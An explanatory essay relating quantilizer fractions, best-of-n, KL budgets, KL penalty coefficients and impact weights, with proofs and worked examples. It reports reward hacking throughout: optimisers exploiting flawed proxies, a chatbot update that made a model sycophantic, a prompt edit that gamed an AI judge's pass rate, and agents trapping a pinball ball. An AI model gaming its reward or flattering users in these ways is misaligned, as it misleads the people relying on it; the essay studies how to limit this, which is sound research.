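# How quantile size, KL budgets and penalty coefficients correspond, and whether impact penalties fit the same scheme

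## Four ways to hold an optimiser close to a baseline

An optimiser is a system that searches for the action with the highest score. In artificial intelligence, the score usually comes from a reward function that people wrote by hand, or from a reward model, a neural network trained on human judgements to predict which outputs people prefer. In both cases the score, usually called the proxy reward and written U here, stands in for what the designers want and may leave out something important. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the example of an agent meant to win money on the stock market, whose score does not depend on whether it crashes the market. A harm that the proxy omits is called a hidden cost.

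One response is to hold the agent close to something its designers already trust. They can have it sample from the higher-scoring part of ordinary behaviour instead of taking the single best action. They can also penalise it for departing from ordinary behaviour, set a fixed limit on how far it departs, or penalise it for the changes it makes to the world. Each method has a number that the designer must choose, and it is not obvious whether these numbers all belong on one scale.

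### Why more optimisation can make the result worse

Suppose a basketball coach recruits from the people who walk past the gym and can measure only their height. Taller people tend to be more skilled, so picking at random from the tallest tenth of passers-by beats picking at random from all of them. Recruiting the tallest person in the world would not beat a random pick, because the link between height and skill holds among ordinary heights and that person is far outside that range. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a post that sorts the ways a measure fails once people optimise it, uses the example of Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, who needed leg braces to walk.

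The passers-by are the coach's base distribution, written p0. A base distribution is the trusted distribution over actions or outputs from which departures are measured. For a language model, it is usually the model before anyone optimised it against a reward.

An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) is small enough to check by hand. A text generator has three possible outputs. Two are common, at 49% each, with true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The last appears 2% of the time and has an acceptability of only 0.4, but it triggers a spurious part of the score. The proxy rewards come out at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the proxy ranks the two common outputs correctly and puts the rare bad one on top. Now draw n outputs from the generator and keep the one with the highest proxy reward, a procedure that goes by the name best-of-n. The averages are then:

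| n | Proxy reward | True acceptability | Chance of the rare bad output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.587 | 0.808 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 | 8% |
| 19 | 0.626 | 0.741 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 | 87% |

The first few extra draws mostly make the mediocre output less likely, but later draws mostly make the bad one more likely. By n = 19 the result is worse than with no optimisation, even though the proxy reward is still rising.

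Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same curve in language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller proxies on its scores. They optimised against the proxies by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model's weights to raise its reward. Under both methods, the "gold" score from the large reward model rose at first and later fell. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

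A related failure occurred in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI began rolling the update back three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update changed the proxy more than it increased pressure on an old one, but it involved the same kind of gap between what the proxy rewarded and what the company wanted.

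Optimising a flawed proxy does not always make true quality rise and then fall. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant is wrong about every output but harmless, because it still ranks them correctly. True quality can also stay flat. In one production system that Wahi describes, an automatic prompt edit copied an AI judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the judge's pass rate for the system's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. The effect of optimisation depends on whether the proxy's errors lie among the outputs that optimisation favours.

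### Measuring a departure from the base distribution

Suppose an assistant answers candidly 90% of the time and with flattery 10%, a distribution we call p0. After some training it does each half the time, and we call this new distribution p.

The density ratio of an output is the probability the agent gives it divided by the probability the base distribution gives it. The ratio is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for candour and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for flattery. Three common measures of departure each summarise these ratios in a single number.

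KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average, under the agent's distribution, of the logarithm of the density ratio:

KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511

Max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest density ratio, so only flattery counts:

max-divergence = ln 5 = 1.609

Chi-squared divergence is the variance of the density ratio under the base distribution, where the ratio always averages 1:

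chi-squared = 0.9 × (0.556 − 1)² + 0.1 × (5 − 1)² = 0.178 + 1.600 = 1.778

The two logarithmic measures are in nats when they use natural logarithms and in bits when they use logarithms to base 2. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, so the assistant's KL divergence of 0.511 nats is 0.737 bits. An output that has become twice as likely has a log ratio of one bit, and one that has become about 2.718 times as likely has a log ratio of one nat. Gao and colleagues put the KL divergence of best-of-n at about 6 nats when n is 1,000 and about 10 nats when n is 60,000. Chi-squared divergence has no such unit because it is not a logarithm.

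All three belong to the family of Rényi divergences, which are indexed by a parameter called the order and never fall as the order rises. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) describes the family in detail. KL divergence has order 1, chi-squared enters at order 2 as ln(1 + chi-squared), and max-divergence has infinite order. For the assistant, the three values are 0.511, 1.022 and 1.609, respectively. Much of the disagreement about these methods starts from the difference between KL divergence, which is an average over what the agent does, and max-divergence, which is a worst case.

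KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping them would change the assistant's figure from 0.511 to 0.368. The usual version for this purpose puts the agent's distribution first. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this version becomes large when the new model puts substantial probability where the reference model puts little. If the agent does something that has zero probability under the base distribution, the divergence is infinite.

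### The settings

A q-quantilizer, proposed by Taylor, samples from the base distribution restricted to its top fraction q by proxy reward. A coach who picks at random from the tallest tenth of players is a quantilizer with q = 0.1. The setting for best-of-n is n, the number of draws.

A KL budget, B, is a fixed upper limit on the KL divergence from the base distribution. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) call such a limit, which they write as K, the consensus recipe against over-optimisation. The KL coefficient, β, is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence, so the agent maximises its average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence. Lambert calls this kind of penalty the most popular form of regularisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback as of 2026. Symbols differ between authors, and the β of Aouad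 and colleagues is the inverse of the β here, so a large value in their paper means a weak penalty.

The impact weight, λ, multiplies a charge on the change the agent makes to the world.

| Setting | Unit | Allows more optimisation when | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | fraction | smaller | sampling rule |
| n | number of draws | larger | sampling rule |
| B | nats | larger | limit |
| β | reward per nat | smaller | price |
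| λ | reward per unit of impact | smaller | price |

### A price or a limit

A penalty works like a tax on emissions, which sets a price per tonne and leaves the total open. The coefficient β sets how much is subtracted from the agent's objective for each nat of divergence, but doesn't fix how far the agent diverges. A budget works like a cap on total emissions. B is the most divergence the agent may use, and setting it leaves open how much reward one more nat would have brought.

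A large enough proxy reward can therefore outweigh a penalty, but it cannot override a fixed limit. Quantilizers and best-of-n behave like limits because both cap the density ratio, however high an action's proxy reward is.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for using limits when a requirement is not negotiable. They write that a penalty coefficient "has no meaning on its own", because it only weighs one quantity against another that may have different units. With a limit, the designer states the wanted result in the units of the quantity being limited. In their example, at least half of a neural network's weights must be zero. Finding a penalty coefficient that achieved this took seven full training runs, while a method that used the limit directly needed one. They do not extend the argument to soft preferences, for which they accept that a penalty may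 be the better tool. How far closeness to a base distribution is a requirement rather than a preference depends on what the designer wants from it.

### Two kinds of baseline

For q, n, B and β, the baseline is a distribution over actions or outputs that describes what a person, or the original model, would probably have done. Impact penalties mostly use a state of the world as the baseline instead. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives a general form in which the penalty depends on how far the actual state is from the state that some default policy, often doing nothing, would have produced.

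An agent can be close to one baseline and far from the other. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that leaves the front door open when it goes shopping, and the wind knocks over a vase. People often leave doors open, so the action may be quite probable under a human base distribution, but it changes the room. A robot that hopped to the door on one leg and shut it on the way out would behave very oddly but leave the room as it was.

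### Four views of how the settings relate

One view is that quantile size, KL budget, penalty coefficient and impact weight all set departure from a baseline on a single scale, so a designer who knows one can work out the rest. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives part of this correspondence for KL divergence. A policy that is optimal under a KL penalty is also optimal under a KL limit equal to the divergence it reaches, and for each limit there is a penalty under which the same policy is optimal. Impact weights would fit on the same scale if someone could express impact as a divergence.

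Others accept the common scale but argue that equal values on it do not give equal protection. Gao and colleagues plotted reinforcement learning and best-of-n against KL divergence, found that reinforcement learning used far more KL, and advised against using KL to compare the two methods. They add that a very small but well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. Wahi likewise warns that a small departure can concentrate probability on an exploit that was already near the baseline. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which covers training against automatic checkers of a model's answers, distinguishes what a penalty controls from what it guarantees about correctness.

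On another account, the impact weight is a different kind of quantity, because it sets the penalty for changes in the state of the world, which the definition of KL divergence does not refer to. Lindner and colleagues note that λ must in general also do a "unit-conversion" to make impact comparable with reward, and a rate for converting broken vases into units of reward need not have an equivalent in nats.

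The remaining view compares the settings by purpose rather than by units. It treats each one as an allowance for error in the reward, so the less a designer trusts U, the tighter the setting should be. Lindner and colleagues quote a suggestion from the inventors of one impact penalty that λ loosely expresses how wrong the designer believes the specified reward might be. Aouad and colleagues' result fits this view for KL budgets, since in their model the right budget grows with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons behind the proxy. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a worst-case reward from a KL cost on how far an adversary may distort the designer's beliefs about the reward, but it treats the coefficient on that cost as distinct from, and not necessarily equal to, the β that holds the policy near its reference.

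## Quantile size as a cap on probability ratios

The argument that all the settings lie on one scale starts with the quantilizer, whose setting q is a fraction. A q-quantilizer earns the most proxy reward of any policy that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. Choosing q therefore sets a limit of ln(1/q) nats on max-divergence. Taylor's proof is short, and its first half gives the quantilizer its safety guarantee.

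### The top fraction and its ties

Sort the actions by proxy reward and go down the list from the top until the actions passed have a total base probability of q. The proxy reward at that point is the cutoff, t. A q-quantilizer samples from the base distribution restricted to the part of the list above that point. The probabilities in that part add up to q, so to make them add up to 1 we divide each of them by q:

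Q(a) = p0(a)/q when U(a) > t

Q(a) = 0 when U(a) < t

The density ratio is 1/q above the cutoff and 0 below it.

Actions that score exactly t need a rule, because the top fraction may end partway through them. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, puts tied actions in an arbitrary order and lets the fraction end wherever it falls among them. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) avoids the arbitrary order by sharing what is left among the tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities:

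Q(a) = (p0(a)/q) × (q − P(U > t)) / P(U = t) when U(a) = t

Here P is probability under p0. The last factor lies between 0 and 1, so the density ratio at the cutoff lies between 0 and 1/q. Both rules give the same average proxy reward, since tied actions have equal scores.

The text generator in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* illustrates the rule. Its proxy ranks the rare bad output first, then the good one, then the mediocre one. With q = 0.1, the bad output rises from 2% to 20%, a ratio of 10. The good output is at the cutoff, so it rises only from 49% to 80%, a ratio of about 1.6, and the mediocre output never appears. True acceptability averages 0.80, compared with 0.743 under the base distribution. With q = 0.02, the quantilizer always produces the bad output, and acceptability falls to 0.4.

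### Why expected cost grows by at most 1/q

Let c(a) be any hidden cost, written as a number that is never negative. The quantilizer's expected cost satisfies

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (p0(a)/q) c(a) = E_p0[c]/q

The middle step replaces each Q(a) with p0(a)/q, which is at least as large. Because c(a) is never negative, the replacement can't lower the sum.

MIRI states that the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if the designer doesn't know the cost function c. Suppose ordinary trading by people crashes the market on one day in a million. A 0.01-quantilizer that picks each day's trades from their behaviour then crashes it on at most one day in ten thousand, regardless of what causes crashes or how poorly the proxy accounts for them. That rate may still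 be unacceptable, and the bound would be higher if ordinary trading caused crashes more often.

The cost c must never be negative, so helpful side effects can't offset harmful ones. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have an unmodelled side effect worth +100 and the other half have one worth −100. Ordinary behaviour then looks harmless on average, but an agent can put all its probability on the harmful half with a density ratio of only 2, and lose 100 every time. The cost bound still holds, but it allows this loss, because the harmful half gives the base distribution an expected cost of 50 and a ratio of 2 can double that to 100. MIRI lists this as a known weakness of quantilizers, which do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

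Carey works out how the guarantee changes with what the omitted part of the reward can be. Suppose the omitted part averages at least −k under the base distribution. If it is never positive, the quantilizer's true performance is at least

E_Q[U] − k/q

which is the cost bound again, in units of reward. If the omitted part can be as high as some positive number m, the guarantee drops by a further m(1/q − 1). This is because harmless-looking averages may now hide larger harms behind benefits. If the omitted part has a lowest value but no highest one, the best guarantee comes either from copying the base distribution or from taking the top-scoring action, and no quantilizer in between improves on both. If it has no limit in either direction, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee at all. So the case for quantilizing rests on the belief that the proxy's mistakes are mostly overestimates.

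The inequality holds for any non-negative quantity, not only harm. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the squared error of an automated judge that stands in for expensive human reviewers. Experts label a small sample of outputs, and the developers use those labels to correct the judge before training the model against it. The paper bounds how far the result falls short of training on the experts' own scores. The bound multiplies the judge's remaining error on the labelled sample by the largest density ratio between the policies that training might produce and the distribution that supplied the sample. Taylor keeps that ratio small by restricting the policy, whereas this paper does so by drawing more of the labelled sample from outputs that optimisation might later favour. On clinical notes and a controlled sycophancy task, this reduced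 reward hacking, but labelling the base model's typical outputs did not.

### Why no other policy does better under the same cap

Conversely, if a policy P has an expected cost at most 1/q times the base distribution's for every possible hidden cost, then its density ratio never exceeds 1/q. Suppose P gives some action b a probability greater than p0(b)/q. If the cost is 1 for b and 0 for every other action, the expected cost is P(b) under P and p0(b) under the base distribution, so P breaks the requirement. The bound on the ratio also means that P can never take an action that the base distribution never takes.

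This step depends on guarding against every possible harm, including one caused only by the action whose probability the agent has raised most, as if an adversary had chosen the harm after seeing the policy. A designer with good reason to think that harms were spread evenly over many actions could let a few ratios exceed 1/q without expecting much more damage.

It remains to show that the quantilizer earns the most proxy reward among the policies that respect the cap. Take any other such policy P and compare:

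E_Q[U] − E_P[U] = Σ (Q(a) − P(a)) × (U(a) − t)

Subtracting t from U(a) doesn't change the sum, because the probabilities in Q and P both add up to 1. Above the cutoff, Q(a) equals the cap, so Q(a) − P(a) is at least 0, and U(a) − t is positive. Below the cutoff, Q(a) is 0, so Q(a) − P(a) is at most 0, and U(a) − t is negative. At the cutoff, U(a) − t is 0. No term in the sum is negative, so the expected utility of P cannot exceed that of Q.

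A q-quantilizer therefore maximises the proxy reward subject to a max-divergence budget of ln(1/q). The budget is 2.30 nats for q = 0.1 and 4.61 nats for q = 0.01, and each halving of q adds one bit (0.69 nats). This conversion needs no information about the task, the proxy reward or the base distribution, which makes it the strongest piece of evidence for a common scale.

A quantilizer doesn't always reach the maximum ratio that q allows. If the top-scoring action has a base probability greater than q, the quantilizer always takes it, so that action's probability ratio can't go any higher. In the text generator, q = 0.01 allows a ratio of 100, but the top-scoring output has a base probability of 2%, so the quantilizer produces it every time at a ratio of 50.

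### The best value as a minimum

The problem of earning the most reward under the cap has a dual, which is a minimisation problem with the same answer. Write (x)⁺ for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. For any policy P that respects the cap, and for any number t at all,

E_P[U] = t + E_P[U − t] ≤ t + E_P[(U − t)⁺] ≤ t + E_p0[(U − t)⁺]/q

The first inequality drops the negative terms. The second is the cost bound again, applied this time to (U − t)⁺, which is also never negative. P does not appear on the right-hand side, so every choice of t gives an upper limit on what any policy under the cap can earn. When t is the quantilizer's cutoff, both inequalities become equalities. It follows that

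best average proxy reward under the cap = minimum over t of { t + E_p0[(U − t)⁺]/q }

In finance, this formula gives the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst fraction q of outcomes. *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (Ang, Sun and Yao, 2015) proves that this equals the highest average loss under any reweighting of the outcomes whose density ratio is capped at 1/(1 − α), so the paper's α is 1 − q here. The paper also shows that the minimum falls at the cutoff, and its proof splits ties proportionally, as the definition above does. Only the sign differs, since a risk manager averages over the worst 5% of losses while a 0.05-quantilizer averages over the best 5% of rewards.

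Suppose the proxy reward is uniform on [0, 1] under the base distribution. The average excess over t is then (1 − t)²/2. With q = 0.1, setting t = 0.8 gives an upper limit of 1.0, which is uninformative because no score exceeds 1, and t = 0.95 gives 0.9625. The lowest limit is 0.95, at t = 0.9, which matches the average of the scores between 0.9 and 1, as expected.

### Putting a price on the ratio

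A cap on the density ratio can also become a price. *when to use quantilization* credits V. Kosoy with the argument that quantilizers give the best lower limit on true value when hidden effects can only be harmful. Kosoy's own version, which also covers sequences of decisions, reduces for a single decision to an agent that maximises

E_P[U] − η × (largest value of P(a)/p0(a))

The penalty coefficient η is the reward subtracted for each unit of the largest density ratio. If ordinary behaviour has an expected hidden harm of at most η, the agent's expected hidden harm is at most η times its largest ratio, which is the total penalty. It reaches that bound when the full η comes from the action with the largest ratio.

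Once the largest ratio is fixed at 1/q, the best policy is the q-quantilizer, so the agent only has to choose q. Suppose it raises the largest ratio by a small amount ε. Each action above the cutoff can then gain ε × p0(a) in probability, and this probability comes from actions at the cutoff, which score t. The gain in average reward is ε × E_p0[(U − t)⁺], and the extra charge is ε × η. The agent should keep loosening the cap until the two are equal:

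η = E_p0[(U − t)⁺]

The right-hand side is the base distribution's expected excess over the cutoff. It is also the shadow price of the ratio cap, meaning the extra reward from loosening the cap by one unit. If η is greater than the gap between the average and lowest proxy rewards, this extra reward is always less than η, so the agent copies the base distribution.

The quantilizer's expected utility is t + E_p0[(U − t)⁺]/q, and its worst-case expected hidden loss is η/q. If η equals the expected excess, E_p0[(U − t)⁺], subtracting the loss leaves t. So if ordinary behaviour has an expected hidden loss of at most this η, the agent's expected true performance is at least its cutoff t, and no other policy has a better guarantee.

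For the uniform proxy reward, the cutoff is t = 1 − q and the expected excess is q²/2. Setting this equal to η gives

q = √(2η)

for η up to 0.5, where the agent copies the base distribution. Some values are:

| Ratio price η | q | Largest ratio | Max-divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | Reward after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
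| 0.02 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.61 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| 0.00005 | 0.01 | 100 | 4.61 | 0.995 | 0.99 |

Dividing the penalty coefficient η by 100 divides q by 10, but only because the scores are uniform. In the text generator, any η between 0.0004 and about 0.072 gives q = 0.51, which excludes the mediocre output and produces the bad one about 4% of the time. Below that range, q drops to 0.02 and the agent always produces the bad output. Above it, q is 1. Penalty coefficients can still be put on the same scale as caps, but the conversion depends on the task. A designer who knows q immediately knows the max-divergence budget, but also needs to know how the proxy reward is distributed above the cutoff to find the matching η.

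### What happened when researchers built quantilizers

The guarantees above hold for an agent that samples exactly from the top fraction of a known distribution. A trained agent only approximates this sampling, so the guarantees may not hold for it.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test of a quantilising agent. Agents moved around a small grid with one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9. Another tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, got high observed reward but low true reward. The quantilising agent observed about as much reward as Q-learning and earned much more true reward, though with much more variance. Its best setting depended on the number of goal tiles, which a designer wouldn't necessarily know in advance.

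Carey's experiments used human demonstrations and harder tasks. In each experiment, Carey replaced the real objective with a proxy, ranked the demonstrations by that proxy, and trained a neural network to imitate those in the top fraction q. Carey compared this network with an imitator trained on all the demonstrations, which is a quantilizer with q = 1, and with a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximise the proxy. Carey ran five random seeds.

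| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True objective | What the optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 3,835 | Forward lean at the ankle | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

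In all three tasks, the optimiser got a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers did better on the true objective. They compared much less favourably with plain imitation, which is the relevant baseline for deciding whether to use the proxy at all. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 substantially outperformed the imitator, but those with larger q hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is true of the optimisers in all three tasks but of imitation only in Hopper.

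The results also don't match the theory. The quantilizer had a guarantee only in Video Pinball, the one task where the omitted part of the reward could never be positive, yet the clearest success was in Hopper. Carey suggests two sources of error: the agents saw samples from the base distribution instead of the distribution itself, and the networks only approximated its top fraction. The first problem looks serious because the top fraction could contain so few demonstrations. The reported results include quantilizers with q = 0.01 (although the methods description gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5), and the top hundredth of the demonstrations is about 38 runs in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball.

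Another problem with the Hopper result is that the trained agent could take actions that were unavailable to the demonstrators. The demonstrators could apply a force of −1, 0 or +1 at each joint, but the agent applied the average of the forces that its network predicted, which will often be a fraction. An action with zero base probability has an infinite density ratio, so the best-performing quantilizer in the study probably did not respect the cap that defines a quantilizer. Carey's experiments are evidence that imitating the better demonstrations can avoid some reward hacking, but they are weak evidence about the 1/q bound.

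Direct tests since then are hard to find. In 2024, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* named only Taylor, Everitt and colleagues, and Carey as having investigated quantilization. Later experiments on language models have mostly tested related methods. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a version of best-of-n that draws a random number of samples. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) compares that method and two others, one with a chi-squared penalty, to a pessimistic form of best-of-n. The pessimistic form resisted reward hacking better with up to 512 samples. None of these methods samples from a fixed top fraction.

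Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a project proposal for the 2025 AI Safety Camp, proposed testing quantilization in deep reinforcement learning and possibly in small language models. It does not seem to have led to published results, but it contains a useful idea about training. A quantilizer gives every action above the cutoff the same weight and every action below it none, and this sudden jump is awkward for learning algorithms. Kolb replaces it with a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 around the cutoff. As the curve gets steeper, the method approaches a quantilizer. If the cutoff moves far above any reward the agent can reach, only the lower tail of the curve matters, and there the weights grow exponentially with reward, as they do under a KL penalty.

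## KL penalties and KL budgets as one setting

A cap on the density ratio and a penalty on it both lead to a quantilizer. A KL budget and a KL penalty also share a family of optimal policies, but a different one. Whether a designer limits the agent to B nats of divergence or penalizes it by β per nat, the best policy is the base distribution p0 reweighted in proportion to exp(U/β). Each budget that the agent uses in full corresponds to exactly one β, so a designer who knows how the proxy reward is distributed under p0 can convert one setting into the other.

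The result applies to many current methods. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists reinforcement learning, direct preference optimisation, controlled decoding and fine-tuning on best-of-n outputs among the methods whose core objective is to maximise reward minus a KL penalty.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Write KL(P‖p0) for the KL divergence of a policy P from the base distribution. The agent chooses P to maximise

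E_P[U] − β × KL(P‖p0)

with β greater than 0. Now define a tilted policy:

P_β(a) = p0(a) × exp(U(a)/β) / Z, where Z = E_p0[exp(U/β)]

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This reweighting is called Boltzmann tilting, after the distribution of the same form in statistical physics. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward of each action through its tilted probability:

U(a) = β ln Z + β ln(P_β(a)/p0(a))

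Substituting this into the objective gives

E_P[U] − β × KL(P‖p0) = β ln Z + β × E_P[ln(P_β/p0) − ln(P/p0)] = β ln Z − β × KL(P‖P_β)

The base distribution cancels out of the bracket, leaving the divergence of P from the tilted policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so P_β is the only maximiser and the objective's maximum is β ln Z. The argument requires only that Z be finite, which is guaranteed if the proxy reward has an upper limit, and it uses no calculus. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula through statistical physics, control theory and reinforcement learning, and remarks that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

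Suppose an agent has three actions, with base probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 0.5, the factors exp(U/β) are 1, 7.39 and 54.6. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 0.900, 0.665 and 0.546, which add up to Z = 2.111. The tilted policy takes the three actions with probabilities of about 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26. Its expected reward is 0.83 and its KL divergence is 0.92 nats, so the objective is 0.83 − 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.37, which equals β ln Z.

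Copying the base distribution would score 0.11 with no penalty. Always taking the best action would score 2, but the divergence would be ln 100 = 4.61 nats and the penalty 2.30, leaving −0.30. The last equation also implies, as Dandapanthula and colleagues note, that any policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its divergence from the tilted policy.

Unlike a quantilizer, a tilted policy has no cutoff. Each additional β of reward multiplies an action's odds by e (about 2.72), and every action with nonzero probability under the base distribution keeps a nonzero probability. In the example, the agent still takes the worthless action 43% of the time.

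For a language model, an action is usually a whole text, and tilting whole texts differs from tilting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, derive the tilted policy for text in which each token depends on recent ones. Each token's probability then includes a factor for the rewards that may follow it. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, study the case where the reward is the model's own log-probability for the text. Tilting then raises each text's probability to the power 1 + 1/β before rescaling. They show that lowering the sampling temperature token by token generally gives a different distribution, because it ignores the tokens that come later.

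### The tilted policy as a Bayesian update

The formula for P_β has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the base model as the prior, exp(U/β) as the evidence from the reward, and the tilted policy as the posterior. Training with a KL penalty then amounts to variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching for the closest distribution that a model can represent.

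To make exp(U/β) a probability, subtract a constant from the rewards so that the highest is 0, as *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* does. The constant cancels in Z, so the policy stays the same. In the three-action example the rewards become −2, −1 and 0, and at β = 0.5 the factors become 0.018, 0.135 and 1. Suppose someone draws 10,000 actions from the base distribution and accepts each one with the probability given by its factor:

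| Reward | Drawn | Chance of acceptance | Accepted | Share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 0.018 | 165 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 900 | 0.135 | 122 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.26 |

The accepted actions are distributed according to the tilted policy. A larger β brings the acceptance probabilities closer together, so acceptance gives less information about the action and the posterior stays closer to the prior. A quantilizer works the same way, except that it accepts every action above its cutoff and none below. Korbak and colleagues describe a similar posterior for a dialogue system that must never curse, in which outputs with curses get probability zero and the others keep their original relative probabilities.

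Korbak and colleagues use this reading to argue that the KL penalty is more than a practical fix. Maximising reward alone makes a language model put all its probability on its highest-scoring outputs, even if the reward is perfect. They also note that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty degrades the text, while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning do about as well as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They conclude that both approaches succeed because they minimise a divergence.

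That conclusion depends on what the model is for. In an online discussion of the paper, one participant objected that a system should usually give the output that looks best, and that a designer who wants variety should put it into the reward. Another replied that staying close to existing data is important if nobody can give reliable feedback on hard tasks. I can't settle this from the algebra, which is the same in either case.

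 The Bayesian reading also leaves β open, and Korbak and colleagues accept that it offers limited guidance on choosing such settings.

### From a limit to a price

Now suppose the designer fixes a budget instead. The agent maximises E_P[U] subject to KL(P‖p0) ≤ B. The Lagrangian adds the unused part of the budget to the reward, multiplied by a number β that is at least 0:

L(P, β) = E_P[U] + β × (B − KL(P‖p0))

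For any policy within the budget, the bracket is at least 0, so E_P[U] is at most L(P, β). Apart from the constant βB, the Lagrangian is the penalised objective, whose maximum is β ln Z. Therefore

E_P[U] ≤ βB + β ln E_p0[exp(U/β)]

for every policy within the budget and every positive β. As with the ratio cap, the dual problem is to find the lowest of these upper limits, this time by varying β.

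With a budget of 0.5 nats in the three-action example, β = 1 gives a limit of 0.698 and β = 0.5 gives 0.624. The lowest limit is 0.603, at β ≈ 0.615. The tilted policy for that β uses 0.5 nats and earns 0.603, so no policy within the budget can earn more.

This match is an instance of strong duality, which means that the lowest upper limit on reward equals the best achievable reward. It holds because the problem is convex and at least one policy has a divergence strictly below the budget B. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) points out that the base distribution is such a policy whenever B > 0, since its divergence from itself is 0.

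Convexity matters because it determines the shape of the curve that plots the best achievable reward against the budget B. An agent can toss a coin to choose which of two policies to follow. This mixture earns the average of their rewards, and its KL divergence is at most the average of theirs. The curve therefore never dips below a straight line between two of its points. This means that at every point with B > 0, there is a straight line that touches the curve and lies on or above it everywhere else, and the slope of that line is β.

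Both conditions matter. If the agent cannot represent every distribution, the mixture may be unavailable and the curve can have dents that no such line touches. A budget can then select a policy that no penalty coefficient selects. Unless all actions score the same, the curve is vertical at B = 0, so no finite β reproduces the base distribution exactly.

The slope also shows that β is the marginal value of the KL budget, in units of reward per nat. If B rises by a small amount ε, the upper limit βB + β ln Z rises by βε, and readjusting β changes it only by a much smaller amount. In the example, lowering β from 0.50 to 0.49 raises the divergence from 0.917 to 0.972 nats and the expected reward from 0.832 to 0.859. The gain is about 0.495 of reward per nat, which lies between the two values of β as it should. With a penalty of 0.5 per nat, an agent keeps moving away from the base distribution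 until the reward gained per additional nat falls to 0.5.

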